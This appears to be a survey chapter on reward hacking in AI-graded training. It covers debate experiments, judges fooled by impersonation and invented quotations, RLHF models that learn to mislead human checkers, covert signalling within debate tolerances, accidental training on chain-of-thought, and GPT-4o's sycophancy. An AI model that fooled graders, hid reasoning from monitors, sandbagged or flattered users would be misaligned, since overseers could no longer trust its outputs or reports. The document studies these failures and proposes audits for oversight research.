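At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate with full reinforcement learning in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

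The judge stayed frozen. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at first, but the policy soon overtook it. The researchers kept the correct answers out of training, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

On held-out problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% when Alice trained alone against the judge, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point gain from debate is based on three runs without debate and four with it. The researchers warn that their statistics overstate its certainty because several answers to the same problem are not independent.

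Without Bob, accuracy fell after its peak as the reward kept rising, whereas with Bob it levelled off near the peak. This difference matters more than the two points because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

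TP and TN are the numbers of correct acceptances and correct rejections, and FP and FN are the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections. A perfect judge scores 1 and a random one about 0. The shop's judge, which misgraded two of ten answers, scores 14/24, or 0.58. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone but took much longer to fall under debate.

Alice's solutions showed that when she trained alone, she misled the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Under debate, she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but the researchers saw no impersonation.

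Other changes to the judge's task did not help. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one. The gains from debate were found on problems with definite answers, using a judge that closely resembles the policy, so they may not carry over to essays or research plans.

### Why the opponent needed a word limit

In early runs without a limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. If the judge sides with Bob every time, Alice earns nothing for either right or wrong solutions, so she has no reason to prefer the right ones.

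The researchers therefore penalized Bob for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but did not limit the length of his private reasoning. All three limits prevented the collapse, but a short limit can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

Bob remained dishonest despite the limits. His reward depended only on Alice losing, so he ended up rarely conceding and often quibbling over the wording of the problem, whether his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against Alice. With a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words, he invented quotations from Alice's solution and used capital letters for emphasis. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped this judge, and accuracy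 nearly matched that of two-turn debate with the normal judge, although her rebuttals were also full of capitals and accusations.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a lying Bob because only Alice's first answer reaches users. They compare him to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth. His lies do little damage if they work about equally well against all of Alice's correct answers. If they work mainly against one kind of correct answer, Alice may learn to avoid that kind, as the policies trained by strict judges learned to avoid former capitals.

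### Rising accuracy under a worsening judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment and found that the judge got worse. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. With the weaker judge, debate training produced more accurate solutions than training without an opponent, but less accurate solutions than training with rewards for correct answers.

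In the four-turn version, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The opponent had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It sometimes agreed with the solution in its first reply and then attacked it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer respond. The same trend appeared more gradually with the Qwen judge.

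Accuracy can keep rising under such a judge if it still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still receives 0.2 more reward on average than a wrong one. Wells and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the drop in reward that both kinds share. The learning signal is half as strong but still favors correct solutions.

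Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules that reward the opponent only for getting solutions rejected and let it speak last. Both rules also applied in Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debates, where the judge stayed reliable, so they can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of Wells and colleagues' problems and judged solutions almost perfectly at the start, so it had little left to learn except persuasion. Wells and colleagues had also capped each turn, including the private reasoning, at 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was a way of making the problems hard again.

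The visible arguments also differed in length. A 768-token turn has room for several hundred words, while Bob's arguments had at most 150. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' plots come from a single random seed.

It is also unclear whether the opponent has to learn. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen opponent did no better than training without an opponent. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found that optimizing both sides was no better, within the margin of error, than optimizing only the answerer against a fixed opponent. They selected the best of several samples instead of training, which may explain why the two results differ. They also found that extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit.

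### Which judges an opponent helps

A debate opponent is useful only if it notices errors that the judge would miss and the judge then acts on them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested both conditions without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model answered coding or logic problems and a weaker model judged the answers. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the answerer argues for its own solution and nobody replies. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

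| Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% (logic) | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% (logic) | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% (code) | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% (code) | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% (code) | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In those pairings, the opponent was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions less often after the opponent objected, and they summarized its objection as if it were testimony. In the first three pairings, the opponent was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify.

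Debate mainly reduced the rate of false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings, while the rate of false rejections stayed roughly level. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nobody had trained the opponent to win in these tests, which may be why the opponent did not cause the false rejections that Wells and colleagues saw.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later update by the same researchers, adds a mathematics setting and describes the condition as a minimum level of judge capability. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of its problems and still benefited from debate, so that level can't simply be the ability to solve the problem.

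### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always tell which half contains the error. Suppose instead that Alice supports a false conclusion with a hundred claims, all of which must be true for her argument to work. Both debaters know that exactly one claim is false, but finding it would take more computation than either has, so each claim looks 99% likely to be true. Bob has to challenge one, and Alice wins if he picks a true one, which he probably will.

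Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Irving and colleagues' approach counts a failure to refute an argument as evidence for it, but here Bob would also fail to refute an honest argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes 2020 experiments in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. Obfuscated arguments arose naturally in that line of work.

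*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a different task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of looking for the false one. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob gives each of the hundred claims a probability of 0.99. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so on average she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong, and she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find good enough probabilities without using much more computation than Alice.

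However, an honest Alice can lose in the same way. If all hundred claims are true but Bob can't be sure of any of them, he again answers 0.99 each time. As the dishonest version shows, a conclusion can be certainly false even with those probabilities. The protocol therefore accepts only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions still hold if the probabilities of the individual claims change slightly.

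An argument from a hundred software tests can be stable if the conclusion needs only 90 of them to be sound. If each test has a 0.99 probability of being sound, the expected number of unsound tests is one, so the chance of more than ten is at most 1/11, or about 9%, however the failures are related. Alice needs to find only one stable argument for each true conclusion. If no efficient stable argument exists for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false claims through.

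An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who then joined as authors corrected the error. Practical tests have only begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete implementation with trained language models and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

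### People as judges

People may judge debates better than current models do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued about a story that the judge could not read, and human judges outperformed LLM judges under every protocol.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate corrects beliefs that judges already hold, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Small groups did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when they voted after the debate and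 weighted each vote by confidence. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain than people did. When the researchers instructed models to start from true or false beliefs, debate significantly helped two of the five commercial models.

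Panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested debates among small AI judges about whether an answer was right, and no group beat its strongest member working alone.

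Style can mislead human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical strategies: anchoring the reader on an early point, using logical fallacies, using jargon or padding the argument. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. On average, the strategies shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. The estimates for individual strategies ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

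The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six LLM judges, so the average may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Training would also select for persuasive rhetoric, with far more attempts than the 64 manipulated debates in this study.

### Errors that do not average out

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time can still provide a useful training signal if the errors are random. If a judge gives a wrong verdict 30% of the time, independently each time, the majority of 25 verdicts on the same question is wrong only about 2% of the time. Training over many examples averages out random errors in a similar way. But if the judge always gets a certain kind of question wrong, all 25 verdicts are wrong, and training reinforces the error.

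Debaters can make a judge's systematic errors more frequent because they influence which question the judge finally decides. Suppose a judge is systematically wrong about 1% of questions, and a debate could end on any of 300. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 300. Training rewards a debater for steering the debate towards a question the judge gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI-written research, optimization concentrates mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

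The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Bob may use a rule to select a small, fixed fraction of questions and overwrite the judge's answers to them. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. It is hard to decide which questions to count, because a judge may be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions and most of the strange ones that trained debaters raise.

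*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out four claims that a developer would have to defend to argue that debate training had made a system safe. Training must have brought the debaters close to their best possible play, that play must be mostly honest, the system must stay honest in use, and the setting must tolerate the remaining errors. The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids strong arguments so that training cannot reinforce them. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to build debaters that underperform in this way on chosen topics, to study the problem. The second claim holds only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments and the judges are reliable on the questions that debates reach. Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong version of the safety case is possible yet.

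A debater can use the debate to convey unrelated information even when the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a protocol in which one debater, Alice, reports a probability for each step of a long computation and loses only if a report is wrong by more than a set tolerance. She can convey the information by shifting every report slightly within that tolerance. Each shift reveals little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking each report separately would not detect this, so Holland and colleagues propose testing for small deviations that persist across rounds.

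### What to audit in a debate pipeline

An auditor should measure the judge's reliability at several points in training, using a gold check on debates from each point. An ordinary test set is not enough, because trained debaters bring the judge different questions and arguments. The two error rates are more informative than MCC alone, which also depends on how often the policy is right. The shop's judge has an MCC of 0.58 when 60% of answers are correct, but with the same error rates its MCC would be 0.42 if 90% were correct. The auditor should also sort false rejections by kind of question, as with any LLM judge.

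Comparing each side's win rate with the gold check can reveal a dominant opponent. If Alice is right 75% of the time but wins only 30% of debates, the judge must be rejecting a correct answer in at least 45% of debates. A steady win rate is weaker evidence that training is going well, because both sides may be getting better at misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, which showed when each side stopped improving. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further against a frozen Alice to see whether he can find weaknesses that ordinary training missed.

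Argument length is the easiest thing to monitor because it requires no gold check. In the unrestricted runs, Bob's criticisms grew longer before accuracy collapsed, and when Alice trained alone, the judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With the weakened judge, though, responses got shorter even in the three-turn debates that worked best, so a change in length justifies a closer look but does not prove a fault. The auditor can then run a matched-answer test on Bob's criticism, changing only its length or capitalization.

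## Summaries and reasoning written for a grader

People read a summary to learn what is in a document, and they read a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached an answer. They probably won't examine the document or the model directly. If training has distorted the text, the evaluator scores it too highly, and the reader is also misled about the document or the model.

### Summaries trained on human preferences

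In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They hired people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and optimized a policy against it using PPO with a KL penalty. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those the posters had written. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

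The reward model had also learned to favour longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, other people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The researchers trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties to see how far they could optimize against an earlier reward model. The summaries got better at first and then worse, as in the overoptimization curves described earlier, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. The paper includes eight summaries from an overoptimized policy. All eight contain the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting", and six mention an attempted compromise, which none of the human-written summaries of the same posts mention. In one summary of a post about a broken fridge, the landlord "stubbornly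 postponees" the repair.

Nobody would mistake these for good summaries, so a developer who reads a few will notice the problem. Omissions are much easier to miss.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the shop's supplier sends this notice:

> Customers may return lamps within thirty days with a receipt. They can exchange clearance lamps but cannot get a refund. Lamps from the March batch have a faulty plug, and customers should stop using them.

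A model summarizes it as follows:

> Customers have thirty days to return a lamp with a receipt. Clearance lamps are exchange-only.

Both sentences are correct. If the summary had wrongly said sixty days, a checker could have caught the error by comparing that number with the notice. To find the missing warning, which has no sentence in the summary to check, the checker has to go through the notice, decide which facts matter, and look for each one in the summary. Precision, the share of the summary's claims that the notice supports, is two out of two. Recall, the share of the notice's facts that the summary covers, is two out of three, and even that is calculated as if the faulty plug were no more important than the rule on clearance lamps.

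Stiennon and colleagues' labellers scored each summary's accuracy and coverage separately. In one post, a woman had forgotten to give her boss the schedule from her other job, so the boss had given her no shifts that week. They gave the summary "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do" 7 out of 7 for accuracy and for coherence, so a grader that checked only accuracy would have given it full marks, but they gave it 3 for coverage and 2 overall.

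Omissions are common in AI-written summaries. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite a review of 147 summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record did not support. The gap was smaller in a study of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, where 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries are still more informative and faithful than language models' summaries when evaluators set fluency aside.

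The reader can also be a model, as when an agent working on a long task summarizes its own history to save space and then continues from the summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) lists three recurring faults in the weaker summaries: omitted or misdiagnosed failures, outdated descriptions of the files, and premature claims that the task is complete. In one case, the summary presented an old database failure as current, although a later test run had succeeded. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

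### Rewarding supported claims

Rewarding a policy for making claims that its source supports can encourage omissions. Suppose a grader scores the share of a summary's sentences that the notice supports, and the policy states each of the first two facts correctly 95% of the time and the fact about the plug 70% of the time. A summary that includes all three facts scores 0.87 on average, while one that leaves out the plug scores 0.95. Training therefore favours the summary without the warning, even though the grader grades every sentence correctly.

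*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions from retrieved documents. GRPO raised the faithfulness reward to 98.9%, but the copying rate reached 72.8% and the average answer shrank to about 14 words. A copied sentence is as reliable as its source, so it earns the reward without showing that the model can state the facts faithfully in its own words. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but answers still became shorter and emptier, and refusals rose. A penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its output was vacuous. Part of the cause is GRPO's coarse credit assignment, which reinforces empty sentences in high-scoring answers.

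*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that some models reduced their errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding the number of supported claims can instead produce padding. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), one method's reward rose as the model added true but irrelevant claims.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measured this trade-off. Training on factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in precision. When the researchers put much more weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7%.

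A reward for coverage has the opposite weakness. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained to satisfy as many rubric criteria as possible wrote longer answers with more unnecessary and false content. On a set of medical questions, such a policy won 10.6% of comparisons with its starting model. Adding a second reward that required each part of the answer to be necessary and correct raised the win rate to 68.0%, with about the same coverage of the rubric.

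An average over several qualities can hide these losses. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) scored medical answers on five qualities before and after training that rewarded only the final answer. Correctness rose by 0.60 points, relevance by 0.30 and consistency by 0.78, while factual support fell by 0.43 and the score for avoiding overclaiming fell by 0.10. The average rose from 3.42 to 3.65.

### Wrong answers that convinced people

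A grader's weaknesses matter more if human readers share them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognize. They used PPO to train two models with about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs.

For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

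The researchers then hired 35 people to check the answers and 10 students to check the programs, using 250 problems per task. The people checking answers had the passage but only three minutes, too little time to read all of it. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and correct evaluations earned higher pay.

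| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed does not explain the increase. The evaluators did not become careless either. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

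The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, selected misleading passages and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

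When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward had caused the problem. They also tried a method that detects deliberately planted misbehaviour from a model's activations with an accuracy score of 99.3%, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

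These models were small by today's standards, and their evaluators had little time. But Zhou and Wang later found a similar rise in accepted errors when LLM judges did the grading. The problem also matters for current systems. In April 2026, Anthropic tested the monitoring it had used while training Claude Mythos Preview, and a key part of it caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. One that it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

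### Solutions that people could check

A different kind of training can make solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model on school mathematics problems with a reward only for correct answers. The model became accurate, but it began solving each problem several ways in one response, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before training.

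The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. For each problem, a much larger model, the prover, was instructed to write either a correct solution (its "helpful" role) or an incorrect one (its "sneaky" role), and in both roles the solution had to be one the verifier would rate highly. In the next round, a new verifier trained on solutions from all the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones.

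The reward combined the verifier's score with the known answer, so the helpful prover could not get a positive reward for a wrong solution, however convincing. If a solution scored 0.5 above the average for its group, the helpful prover received +0.5 if it was correct and −0.5 if it was incorrect, and the sneaky prover received the reverse. Any solution that scored below average received −1.

Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, until the solutions were as easy to check as those from before training. The prover also became much more accurate, but was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

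Kirchner and colleagues' experiment differs from Wen and colleagues' mainly in the source of the reward. Wen's evaluator never changed and could give a high reward to a wrong answer that looked right. Kirchner and colleagues checked every answer against a key and kept retraining the verifier on mistakes designed to fool it. Their method requires known answers, which the shop would lack for most customer questions. The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but people found them hard to follow.

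The two experiments also show that rewarding correctness is not enough to ensure that people can evaluate the outputs. It made wrong answers less misleading in Wen and colleagues' tests, but it made solutions harder to judge in Kirchner and colleagues'. An auditor should therefore measure both how often the outputs are right and how well people can evaluate them.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

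Many models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for misconduct that the answer would not reveal. Training can make this text less reliable even when the grader sees only the answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that GRPO with a reward for final answers increased unfaithful statements in the reasoning for correct answers.

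If the reasoning affects the reward, training can also change what the model writes in its reasoning. Rewarding clean-looking reasoning can leave the model's behavior unchanged. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi quotes a passage where OpenAI recommends for this reason against putting strong optimization pressure on reasoning. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had accidentally put some optimization pressure on reasoning.

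In April, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that an error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

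Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It pointed to an earlier, separate error that had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. It argued that the newer error significantly reduced confidence in the model's reasoning, and estimated that a few hours' work could have found the error when it first occurred. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning.

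That review praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. In May, however, OpenAI reported that an automated scan of its past training runs had found graders with access to reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the graders had scored 1.5% of episodes, and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI carried out three kinds of check:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards.
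- It measured how well a reader could detect the models' behaviour from their reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It deliberately graded reasoning in separate experiments, nearly all of which exposed more samples than any of the released models had. The properties of the reasoning that it tested did not change substantially.

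Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised about deploying the models. The rest of the concern remained because the checks could miss a small effect. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree about 3% of the time, so a change in 1% of the scores would go undetected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 1% of the affected episodes would be 0.015% of all episodes. Redwood thinks even that fraction could plausibly involve more training than almost any published experiment on the subject, but OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

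The experiments also tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and other properties may respond to training at a different rate. Redwood gave a tentative 3% probability that the exposure had led the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals or similar matters. It added that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, and warned that other parts of training could do more damage, for example when a new model learns from the outputs of older ones whose reasoning was already unreliable.

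### Checking a summary against its source

An auditor who reads the summary first will tend to check the claims it contains rather than look for omissions. Listing the important facts in the source beforehand helps prevent this, but takes time. Lin and colleagues automated the list for hospital records. They trained a model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician's summary would cover. For a new summary, the model ranks the sentences in the notes, and an LLM judge reports which of the top 100 are missing from the summary. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as meaningful omissions by at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 when a language model did the ranking. Because the model learned from clinicians' summaries, it will probably miss anything they routinely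 left out.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test one fact at a time by changing the source. In the shop's notice, an auditor could replace "plug" with "switch", keep the summary fixed, and calculate

Δ = ℓ(summary | original notice) − ℓ(summary | altered notice)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token of the summary. If the summary mentions the plug, the change should make it less likely, and Δ will be large. If the summary omits the plug, Δ should be close to zero.

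The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they covered a chosen fact. Given one summary of each kind, the method ranked the omission correctly 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. The best method that compared only the texts was right 64% of the time. However, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the method's figure to between 59% and 62%. The method is therefore better for choosing which summaries to read than for deciding whether they are complete.

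A third approach is to hide passages of the source and have a model reconstruct them from the summary. If the model cannot recover a passage, the summary may have left out its content. *SUMONE* (2026) uses this test as a training reward, with an LLM judge scoring the reconstructions and a penalty for length. A developer who trains on such a test needs a different one for the audit.

### Checking reasoning against the reward and the conduct

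To check whether reasoning has affected the reward, Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance of seeing none of them is about 0.02%. That chance rises to 22% if 1.5% of episodes expose it and 99% if 0.01% do, so small leaks need a different test. The auditor can change only the reasoning in many recorded episodes and see whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation.

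Auditors can separately check the reasoning against what the model did. OpenAI gave a monitor a programming agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs, and the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. In a test described in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, models received a partly completed attempt to compromise research. When Mythos Preview continued the attempt, it was much more likely than earlier models to produce outputs that misrepresented its reasoning.

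Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model solved mathematics problems just as well. This suggests that, on such problems, the model does not depend on meanings hidden in its exact wording. The test cannot reveal thoughts the model never wrote down, and to find those an auditor needs access to the model's activations. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Anthropic's interpretability tools found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it did not mention this in its reasoning.

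## Tracing a fault in a released model back to its reward

An auditor usually starts with an evaluator and looks for faults it could pass on. After a release, users often notice a model's odd behavior first, and the developer then has to find out which of several rewards caused it. OpenAI has published two such investigations, one into a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and the other into a series of models that kept mentioning goblins.

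### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", to which ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

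OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, and the result depends on how each is weighted. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

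A made-up example shows how separate tests can miss such an effect. Suppose the original reward scores flattering answers 0.25 points below plain ones, and each of three changes raises their relative score by 0.1 points. With any one change, flattering answers still score 0.15 lower, so training discourages flattery in all three tests. With all three changes, flattering answers score 0.05 higher. At a β of 0.02, that difference multiplies the odds of flattery under the optimal policy by e^2.5, or about 12.

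### Why the release went ahead

The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

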